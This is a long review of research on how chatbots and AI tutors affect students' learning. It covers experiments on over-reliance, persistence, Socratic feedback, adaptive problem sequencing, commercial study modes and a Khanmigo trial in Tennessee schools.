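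The harm came from asking for the best move in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking in easy positions, or in ones far beyond the player, made little difference. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial were harmed less, but strong players over-used the button just as beginners did. Similarly, *Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026) reports that earlier experience with AI, or with university study, did not keep students using generative AI from disengaging.

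The gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks after the training. But some of it must come from playing fewer games, and chess is a special case because the program can always find the best move. Glessmer wonders whether advice that students must weigh for themselves would tempt them less. Both groups improved more than club players who did not take part, although the volunteers may already have been keener.

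Students seem to hand over schoolwork in the same way. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI can answer, and they did worse on later supervised questions. The timing suggests that chatbots were the cause, but the tutor's logs don't show whether students were using them.

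### Losing track of what one understands

Students usually discover what they don't understand by getting stuck or making mistakes. A finished answer prevents both, and students can easily mistake following a clear explanation for being able to produce it themselves. This may be why the Turkish students overestimated what they had learned. A student who stops checking the chatbot's answers will also miss its errors.

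The Anthropic experiment that The Decoder reported shows in detail how people learn from mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None had used it before, though more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

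The AI group scored about four points lower on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd. They also did not finish significantly faster. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. While working, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding the ideas that the quiz tested, so fixing them gave programmers practice with those ideas.

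Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
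| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the two who scored 86 percent may just have been good at this. But the table weakens the idea that only time matters, since the people who kept asking the assistant to repair their code took longest and learned least. Typing out the assistant's code by hand was no better than pasting it. If the pattern is real, a student can let AI produce an answer and still learn from it, as long as they then question it.

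Shen and Tamkin gave the programmers reasons to hurry by telling them to work as fast as possible and paying everyone a flat $150. Unlike the Turkish students, the AI group did not misjudge their learning. They rated it lower than the other group rated theirs, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy and wished they had paid more attention. In an early pilot on a different recruitment site, 35 percent of participants used AI against the rules. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

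In spring 2023, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, gave 91 students at a German university 20 minutes to find out whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk. One group searched with Google and the other used ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. The ChatGPT group reported much less mental effort. When the students then wrote a recommendation from memory, the ChatGPT group mentioned an average of 1.2 of seven relevant points, compared with 1.9 for the Google group.

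This evidence is thin because neither group did well, the study lasted one session, and everyone had to use the full 20 minutes even if ChatGPT had answered the question in five. The students also rated their own effort, and one of the questions asked whether it was difficult to connect the main ideas, which may measure confusion as much as useful thinking. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports similar results from seven experiments with 10,462 participants, which support the prediction that people gain shallower knowledge from an LLM's summary than from searching the web, even when the core facts are the same. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with GPT-4o at Middlebury, so a chatbot is not always worse than a search engine.

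The best-known study of mental effort, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Its 54 participants wrote essays in three sessions with an LLM, with a search engine or with no tools. The LLM group had the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different electrodes were less closely related. They also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the LLM wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The former LLM users still had weaker connectivity in some frequency bands.

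None of this shows that ChatGPT damages the brain, or even that the LLM group learned less. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. Weaker connectivity can also reflect a shift of attention, a different strategy or low motivation. In some frequency bands, the LLM group had stronger connectivity than the search group. Quoting a sentence tests memory for wording, and people naturally remember their own sentences better than a chatbot's. The search group, who also relied on a tool, quoted their essays as well as the group without tools.

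### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a chatbot makes people less willing to try the next problem alone, which is a separate question from whether they learn less. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test.

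The AI group began with GPT-5 in a panel beside the questions. Liu and colleagues had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, the panel disappeared without warning and everyone had to do three more problems alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping to measure giving up.

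The AI group did better while they had help. The results for the last three problems were as follows.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Difference in solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | −0.42 SD |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.19 SD |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 SD |

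The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with AI could pass by copying, so this removed 41 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone first without help. In that experiment, the loss in solving was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for reduced persistence therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment.

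Lower scores also don't prove that students gave up, because the control group had more practice from doing all the earlier problems themselves. In the first experiment, skipped problems account for about 9 points of the 16-percentage-point gap between the groups, and wrong answers for the rest.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mostly used GPT-5 to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89 percent. These groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who did not use it may have been more determined.

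Liu and colleagues propose two explanations. When an AI finishes problems in seconds, working alone may start to feel slow and hard, which makes asking for help again more attractive. People who never work unaided also don't find out what they can do. A junior developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes something like this: "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well."

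Glessmer's simpler explanation is that the participants had little reason to persist. They earned about $3 however long they took, and the researchers encouraged them to use AI, then suddenly took it away. The control group earned the same, so the flat fee cannot explain the difference between the groups, but annoyance at losing the tool might. The researchers also tested participants straight after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. Students use chatbots for months, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure whether people form skills, but not at that scale, and that the larger-scale usage data from AI products do not record learning.

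### When it makes sense to hand work over

Some reliance on tools is sensible. Few people do long division by hand, and an accountant who used a calculator all day would not worry about losing the skill. Handing work to a tool can also let people do more. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026), 45 percent described doing familiar work faster and 36.9 percent described doing work that had been beyond them.

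The comparison with schoolwork doesn't hold because the developers' employer wants the software, while the only purpose of giving a 14-year-old twenty equations is to teach the student to solve them. If a chatbot does the exercise, it achieves nothing. The same student could reasonably let a chatbot format the bibliography of a history essay, because the course is not trying to teach formatting.

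Deciding which skills a student should still have without AI is harder. Students need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who does not understand fractions will struggle with algebra. Students need other skills to check the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact commands of a programming language will matter less, while reading code, finding errors and understanding the design will matter more, because people have to supervise what AI writes. Their AI group also fell furthest behind at finding errors. As AI makes fewer mistakes, students will have less need for checking skills, but they will still need the skills that later learning depends on.

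In the chess trial, asking for help did players little harm when the position was far too easy or far too hard for them. This suggests that students can let a chatbot do the steps they have mastered, or that lie well beyond the course, and do the steps they are still learning themselves, though these are the ones they will most want to hand over.

### What students can do about it

A remedy has to change what students do when they would otherwise ask for the answer. Warning them is not enough, because the chess players already understood the risk.

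The most common advice is to attempt a problem before opening the chatbot, so that students still get the practice and find out where they are stuck. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, from people who chose to work that way, such as the programmers who fixed their own errors. In the fourth session of the MIT study, people who had written three essays unaided before they got the LLM remembered more. That result is hard to interpret because the 18 people in the session were writing on topics they had already written about, and Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays better. Hamsa Bastani suggests a delay of 30 seconds before a hint appears, so that students try first even if they hadn't planned to.

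Before an unassisted quiz, students can also write down the score they expect, then compare it with the result. This might have alerted the Turkish students, but it would have done little for the chess players or the programmers, who already knew that relying on AI could hurt their learning.

Other remedies ask students to plan their work or give them metacognitive feedback, which is about how they are working rather than the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback made people delegate less to LLM assistants. However, the experiment by Franco and colleagues showed that delegating less does not guarantee learning more.

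Training students in how to ask for help has had a more encouraging result. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides learners toward specific requests for help while they solve a problem. Knowledge scores rose by 1.9 points with the tool and by 0.3 points with an ordinary version. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have "just pasted the whole code". However, learners' ratings of how well they managed their own study did not differ, so it is unclear whether they would ask good questions without the tool.

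The best evidence on whether such training lasts predates chatbots. Roll, Aleven and colleagues built the Help Tutor, an addition to Cognitive Tutor's geometry course that told students when they were using hints badly. *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (2011) reports two studies of it, the first with 58 students and the second with 67, who also had classroom lessons and practice in self-assessment. Students used hints better in both studies, and in the second they kept doing so on new topics during the month after the support ended. But they did not learn more geometry, as Aleven, Roll and colleagues acknowledge in *Help Helps, but only so Much*.

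## Which tutor designs improve learning in controlled experiments?

In controlled experiments, tutors that step in after a mistake raised scores on unassisted tests by 0.24 SD, and tutors that choose the next practice problem to suit the student raised them by 0.15 SD. Tutors that only withhold answers have mostly prevented the losses that ordinary chatbots can cause. The largest gain came from a physics tutor at Harvard that combined several designs, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

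### Withholding answers and supplying solutions

In the Turkish trial, students who used GPT Tutor did about as well on the exam as students with textbooks. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had both guardrails and the teachers' solutions, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two changes removed the harm seen with GPT Base.

Giving a tutor the solutions makes most sense when its model often gets problems wrong, as GPT Base did about half the time. Newer models need this help less in school mathematics, though a teacher's solution can still steer the tutor toward the method the class uses. Most of the tutors in the experiments below had solutions or an answer key, but none of the researchers tested the same tutor without them, so these experiments can't show how much the solutions help.

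The best-known success with this kind of tutor is PS2 Pal, which Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested at Harvard in the fall of 2023 with 194 students in an introductory physics course for life science majors. They published the study as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) in *Scientific Reports*. In the first week, one group studied surface tension in class while the other studied it at home with the tutor. The next week, the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. Because both groups studied both ways, a difference in ability cannot explain the result.

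PS2 Pal ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes how Kestin set it up. He gave it the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He told it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal only one step per message, and encourage students to try before it gave an answer. Students at home did the same activities as students in class.

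Students in a physics course took a short test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 points after a lesson with the AI tutor and 3.6 after a class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The researchers say the tutor about doubled the learning gain, which implies that students started at about 2.8 points on average and gained about 1.6 with the tutor and 0.8 in class. Final scores were only 22 percent higher with the tutor. Students also spent less time with the tutor than in class, and said they felt more engaged and motivated.

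The AI tutor was compared with a strong alternative. Kestin's classes use active learning, in which students work on problems together while the lecturer gives feedback, and physics teachers generally regard this as better than lecturing. But a class differs from a session at home in many ways besides the AI. Miller points out that in class, well-prepared students get bored while others struggle to keep up. At home, students could set their own pace. The trial had no group that did the same activities at home with printed hints and solutions, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of working alone at a comfortable speed.

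*StudentBench* (2026), a larger experiment, reports that adults preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admission test, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. It has a similar gap, with no group that worked through practice problems without a tutor, so both kinds of tutoring might have added little to the practice itself.

In *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, Potkalitsky notes that the Harvard researchers wrote the tests themselves and that the tutor taught exactly the material on them. Potkalitsky reads the trial as evidence for a tightly scaffolded tutor matched to a short-term test. The class covered the same material, so the match does not explain why the tutor group did better, but the difference could be much smaller on a final exam. The trial lasted only two lessons, and the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom. KQED doubts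 that even Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own.

Kestin thinks the tutor works best for introducing a topic before class, so that students with less background can take part more fully. He does not want it to replace classes. When he tried it as a homework assistant, he saw promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

GPT Tutor and PS2 Pal both had the solutions and gave help one step at a time, but their results were very different. This may be because the Turkish students using GPT Tutor were practising a method from the lesson, while the Harvard students using PS2 Pal were meeting the topic for the first time. That difference also seems to matter with ordinary chatbots.

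### Delaying access to the tutor

Many teachers would want students to work alone before opening the tutor. Fischer and colleagues tested this idea in Berlin in February 2025 by giving 334 university students 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an introductory economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second group also had a GPT-4 tutor that searched the course material for its answers. A third group had to read for 10 minutes before the tutor became available. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

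Students who had the tutor from the start did best, although the researchers had expected the delay to help. They scored 0.34 SD higher than the textbook group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Those who had to wait scored only 0.13 SD higher than the textbook group, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 SD. If the delay made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 7 times in 100, so the experiment is better evidence that the delay did not help than that it did harm.

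Students with free access read for almost six minutes on average before asking their first question, and they asked more questions as they went on. The other group sent many messages as soon as the tutor opened, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think that these students had saved up questions while they read, and that it works better to clear up each point of confusion when it arises.

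Students were wrong about the best approach, at least for this test. Those without a tutor thought students should read for about 17 minutes before using one. The group that had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing more than the textbook group did. It was also about as confident in its answers as the group with free access, although it had gained less.

These results don't show that students can safely open a chatbot before trying their homework. The students in the experiment had no exercises or essay to hand in, so the tutor could not do any work for them, and the researchers had blocked all other websites. Reading first also differs from attempting a problem first, because an attempt shows students what they cannot do, while they can read a page for 10 minutes without noticing that they have misunderstood it. The students who gained most from the tutor were those who had scored below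 average on an earlier test and those who said they were not easily distracted, but the experiment was too small to be sure of these differences.

### Stepping in after a mistake

A tutor can also wait for the student's attempt and then respond to what went wrong, but it is hard to know how it should respond. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback in an online experiment with 400 American adults, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the tutor. The experiment included only people who had just failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem.

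Each participant did three practice problems. In the first, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The participant writes an equation for the fencing. Fencing the full rectangle would take 2x + 2y feet, and the gate reduces that by 10 feet, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

Suppose a student writes x + 2y = 500, which would be right if one side of the yard were completely open. The table shows what the student would see with each kind of feedback, with the explanations summarized. It also gives each group's average practice time and average score on three harder versions of the practice problems, which participants solved afterwards without help.

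| Feedback | What the student sees | Practice time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | "Incorrect", the student's own equation, and 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 | 6.8 min | 41% |
| Generic explanation | The same, plus a labelled diagram and the reason: a full rectangle needs 2x + 2y feet, and the gate saves 10 | 6.8 min | 48% |
| Personalized explanation | All of this, plus two or three sentences on the mistake, such as that the equation leaves out one side of length x | 7.3 min | 42% |
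| Socratic tutoring | No answer at first, only questions that lead toward it | 13.3 min | 54% |

One participant in the Socratic group made this mistake. The tutor first asked how much fence the yard would need without a gate, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y = 500. The tutor then asked how the gate would change the total. The participant returned to x + 2y = 500 because "we don't need that side", which showed that they had treated the gate as filling the whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate filled the side or took up only 10 feet, and the participant then wrote the correct equation.

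A personalized explanation is based only on the student's first equation. The equation x + 2y = 500 shows that a side is missing, but not whether the student forgot it or thought the gate replaced it. A tutor can find out through conversation.

The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points, or 0.24 SD, higher than the average of the two explanation groups, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The evidence is fairly weak, since a gap at least this large would turn up about 5 times in 100 if the methods were equally good. The Socratic group scored only 6 points higher than the generic explanation group alone. But Asher and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that Socratic tutoring would take longer without improving learning, so they had no stake in finding a gain.

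The gain was limited to problems like those in the practice session. On a question that combined several features, the Socratic group did no better than the others. All four groups also improved from 15 percent of the possible points to 64 percent on a problem like the one they had failed at the start, although none of the practice problems covered it. Most of that improvement must have come from trying problems and seeing the correct answers, which all four groups did.

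Personalized explanations were no better than generic ones, and neither kind was reliably better than seeing the correct answer. This matters because developers often advertise tutors as personalized. Participants rated personalized feedback slightly more helpful than generic feedback but scored slightly lower with it, and both differences could be chance. Asher and colleagues suggest that the extra personalized sentences may have been redundant, since participants also read the generic explanation, or may have given beginners too much to take in.

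The main problem with the comparison is that the Socratic group practised for almost twice as long. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the same time on more problems. Asher and colleagues expect that Socratic tutoring would still be better for students with many gaps in their knowledge, but they have not tested this. The Socratic group did not seem to mind the extra time, and found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the explanation groups did.

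The tutor led participants to the right answer after 64 percent of their errors. People who corrected more of their errors with its help scored higher on the test, but they may have been better at mathematics to begin with. The Socratic group got another try, smaller questions, comments on their own errors and an encouraging tone, and any of these could have produced the gain. Asher and colleagues add that a developer could write questions for common errors in advance, as the designers of Cognitive Tutor did with hints, and use an LLM only for unusual ones. The LLM cost about 12 cents per participant, which adds up when a tutor serves millions of students.

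Unlike most chatbots, this tutor started the conversation itself. A tutor that waits in a side panel helps only students who ask for help. In the school trial of Khanmigo that Asher and colleagues cite, students used Khanmigo in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made errors.

### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also help by setting better practice. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Python course for students at ten Taipei high schools from January to June 2025. All students had the same video lectures and the same GPT-4o tutor, which withheld answers until a student had made a real effort. The experiment mainly compared two ways of ordering the practice problems.

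Each of the ten modules had a bank of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty, and students usually had to solve 15. One randomly chosen group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, which is common practice. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem according to how the student was doing.

The researchers had an LLM read the successive versions of each student's code and count only the serious attempts, because knowledge tracing, which relies on right and wrong answers, would not have worked well. Students could submit their code as often as they liked and could not move on until it was right. Nearly everyone failed at first, often because of a typing error, but eventually succeeded.

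Suppose two students each submit six versions of a program before it works. One has the right idea from the start and spends five submissions fixing typing errors, while the other rewrites the logic each time. Knowledge tracing would treat them alike, but the LLM would count one serious attempt for the first student and six for the second, which suggests the first is ready for a harder problem.

The algorithm also used an LLM's rating of how productively the student had talked to the tutor. From this information it estimated how well the student could do at the start of the module, how fast they were improving and how far they could get. It then simulated many sequences of problems and picked the one with the best predicted result. The student got the first problem in that sequence, and the algorithm repeated the procedure after each solution.

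In June 2025, the students took a written exam without digital devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This figure covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. The researchers excluded students who dropped out, appeared to cheat or were not comparable for other reasons. Similar numbers dropped out of the two groups.

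Chung and colleagues say that the 0.15 SD gain may be worth six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. But that yearly rate is for general skills, while the exam covered one programming course. Chung told WSB-TV that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The researchers say that a fixed sequence usually suits the middle of a class, so it is least suitable for students who learn at a different speed. Students with the adaptive sequence solved about as many problems as those with the fixed one, but they spent more time on them and made more attempts. This extra effort statistically accounts for nearly the whole gain. The researchers did not randomly assign effort, though, so something else, such as growing interest in programming,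 may have caused both the effort and the higher scores.

All the students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and The Hechinger Report notes that many were highly motivated. Reluctant students might respond differently. The experiment also didn't test whether the chatbot itself helped, because both groups had it.

### Commenting on a student's own work

Some AI tutors comment on a student's draft instead of holding a conversation. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, studied both approaches in a discrete mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University, where students learn to write proofs.

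The GPTutor system has two parts. The first reviews a proof the student has already written, using the instructor's solution as a reference. It gives general comments and highlights passages with problems. Students can't chat with it, so they can't press it for an answer. The second part is a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to ask questions and give partial hints.

The researchers randomly gave one group access to both tools after the first midterm exam and gave the other group access after the second. While only the first group had GPTutor, its homework scores were about 2.7 points higher than expected from earlier homework. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the first group scored 2.3 points lower than the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The homework advantage disappeared once everyone had access.

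Chen and colleagues then looked at how much each student had used the two tools between the second and third midterms. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third exam, scoring roughly 3 points lower for each additional 100 messages, even after adjusting for their previous exam score and how confident they had been in their ability. Use of the proof reviewer had no clear relationship with exam scores.

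The GPTutor results are weak evidence that the proof reviewer's comments are better than chat. Struggling students used the chatbot more, and they may have done badly anyway. Everyone also had access to both tools. The researchers acknowledge that separating their effects would require an experiment that gives one group only the chatbot and another only the proof reviewer. Students could also use other AI tools for homework, which may have hidden part of GPTutor's effect.

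Even so, the proof reviewer has a practical advantage because students must write something before it responds. A chatbot meant to make students try first depends on instructions and on students' willingness to follow them.

### The study modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Most students will not use a tutor that researchers built for one course, but they can turn on a study mode in the chatbots they already have. OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT at the end of July 2025, and Google followed with Guided Learning for Gemini about a week later. Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes a similar feature in Anthropic's Claude. All three break problems into steps and ask follow-up questions instead of simply giving the answer.

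ChatGPT's study mode asks questions, offers hints, prompts students to reflect and can use earlier chats to adjust its help. If a student asks for the answer, it replies that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). At launch, the mode was a set of system instructions on top of the ordinary model. OpenAI chose this approach so that it could improve the mode quickly, even though this meant "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", according to its *Introducing study mode*. The company planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

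Google's Guided Learning instead uses LearnLM, a family of models that the company developed for teaching, with help from educators and learning scientists (Heymans, 2025, *Guided Learning in Gemini*). The mode can explain a concept, check whether the student has understood it, and produce quizzes and diagrams. Training may make a model's teaching more consistent than instructions alone, but that would not show that students learn more.

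Students can switch both modes off, at any point in a conversation in ChatGPT and with a toggle in the text box in Gemini. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reported in 2025 that OpenAI offered parents no way to lock a child into study mode. Even with a lock, a student could open a different chatbot. A study mode can therefore help a student who wants to learn but would otherwise ask poor questions, though the chess players' growing use of the tip button suggests that it does much less for one who wants to finish quickly.

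There is little independent evidence on these modes. In Tech & Learning's *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, a columnist who has used Guided Learning on and off for more than a year calls it one of the best AI tutors available, but one person's impression cannot show what students learn. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomized trial of LearnLM in British classrooms in May and June 2025. Human tutors supervised the model's sessions, so the results don't apply directly to a student using Gemini alone.

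In a small study, *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) divided 50 students in a summer statistics course at the University of Tehran into three groups. One had no chatbot, one had free use of GPT-4o mini, and one had the same chatbot plus training in how to learn with it, such as asking for reasoning and one hint at a time. The software still let the third group ask for answers, so students could choose whether to follow the training.

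The researchers checked the chats against six rules from the training. Students with training followed 3.2 of the six on average, and students without it followed 2.4, so training only partly changed how students used the chatbot. Students who used it as recommended also tended to do better on quizzes taken without AI. However, the researchers had regrouped students by behavior for this analysis, and only 37 remained, so the students who did better may have been more careful to begin with.

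The study modes also lack some features of the tutors that did well in experiments. PS2 Pal had the lecturer's solutions and notes for each activity, while a student who opens a study mode usually gives it only the problem. Asher's tutor appeared after every error whether or not the participant wanted it, and Chung's algorithm had a bank of problems and a record of the student's work on earlier modules. A good result for one of those tutors is therefore only indirect evidence that a study mode improves learning.

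### Why withholding answers prevents harm more reliably than it produces gains

A chatbot harms learning mainly when students let it do their practice for them. Withholding answers removes that shortcut, and the students then do roughly the same work as classmates with a textbook. There is no particular reason to expect them to learn more unless the tutor also gives them something the textbook lacks.

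A chatbot tutor does not seem to improve learning just by refusing to give answers. Chen and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 GPTutor chats and found that the chatbot had withheld the answer in every one, yet access to GPTutor did not raise exam scores. Some students had kept pressing for solutions instead of working on the questions it asked. Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the teaching style in their tutor's instructions. Every version refused to give direct answers or complete code, and students did about equally well on the exam with all of them, although the order of the problems did make a difference.

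Hints can also reduce how much students have to work out themselves. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, a student has to decide what to do first. If the tutor asks how to get rid of the 5, the student practises the subtraction but not that decision. Students don't get such hints in an exam, which may be why GPT Tutor raised the Turkish students' practice scores but not their exam scores.

The designs that did better than a plain refusal got students to work more. Asher's Socratic tutor kept bringing participants back to a problem until they solved it or used up its hints, and they spent almost twice as long practising. Chung's adaptive sequence kept students working longer on the same number of problems. The Harvard tutor is an exception. Students learned more from it in less time, but the topic was new and they needed explanations as well as practice.

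Withholding an answer can be the wrong choice for a student who has not yet learned the method, because the tutor can ask smaller and smaller questions without reaching one the student can answer. Asher and colleagues expect Socratic tutoring to help little in that case, and suggest that these students may first need longer teaching in the basic skills.

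## What happens when schools and universities give students an AI tutor?

When a school or university gives students an AI tutor and leaves it to them to ask for help, most seldom do. In a two-year trial in Tennessee, students with a tutor gained less than a tenth of a standard deviation (SD) a year, about the same as with the same practice software without AI. Students gained more, around a quarter of an SD, in trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria where teachers built whole lessons around a chatbot. At the University of Maryland, grades were lower in classes that got a tutor, but so few students opened it that its use can hardly explain the gap.

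### Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. It ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended a 25- to 40-minute remedial session every school day in groups of about four to eight.

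In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy. The software assigned exercises based on each student's screening test results, and students could open Khanmigo with one click. Khanmigo uses OpenAI's technology, according to LA School Report, and Khan Academy has configured it to reply with hints and questions instead of answers.

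The other grades carried on with their usual remedial work. Four of the 18 schools used no practice software in these sessions, four used only software, and ten combined software with small-group teaching and worksheets. None of the software had a chatbot. The trial therefore compares one kind of remedial mathematics with another. It also can't separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the exercises, because the chosen grades got both.

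Students in those grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week and gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year than the comparison grades. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when practice time nearly doubled. The difference between the two years could be due to chance.

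Khan Academy exercises alone could explain these results, without any effect from Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low compare them with a study of Khan Academy without the tutor, which estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice in the average classroom and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the time best. Students in the Tennessee trial practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, they would have gained between 0.05 and 0.09 SD from the exercises alone, and they gained 0.08. The Khan Academy study was not randomized, so Khanmigo may still have added a little.

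Khanmigo probably didn't add much because students didn't use it much. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year to records of their exercises. Of these students, 96 percent wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it nothing on two thirds of the days they practised. Even in sessions where they got something wrong, they wrote to it only 17 percent of the time. When students did write after a mistake, they typically sent three messages. The researchers sorted all the messages into five kinds, and the table gives a paraphrased or preset example of each.

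| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "6 x 8" may be doing as little as possible, but a tutor that keeps asking questions also invites short replies. Other messages are clearer. One student wanted Khanmigo to give them the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

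Students who mastered more skills each week on Khan Academy scored higher at the end of term. Among students who mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more did no better. This is only a correlation, since students chose how much to chat. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences in the gain by sex, race, grade or earlier achievement, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out large ones. In the second year, students new to the program gained 0.22 SD and returning students gained 0.09 SD, but the returning students were a small group who were still struggling after a year.

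The scores come from the same screening test that Khan Academy uses to choose each student's exercises, so the program may prepare students for that test better than for others. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which Khan Academy does not use this way, once those results are final.

### Khan Academy's response

Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, calls the result strong for students who are hard to help, more than a quarter of whom had a special-education designation. He argues that the figures of 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the result and prefers a third figure from the paper, 0.14 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

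The third figure adjusts for students who left the remedial program. About 40 percent of the students in the analysis had left by the last term, mostly because their scores had improved. Khan describes 0.14 SD as the gain among students who stayed for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low didn't compare those students directly. That would have biased the comparison against the program, because the students it had helped most would have been missing from the Khan Academy group.

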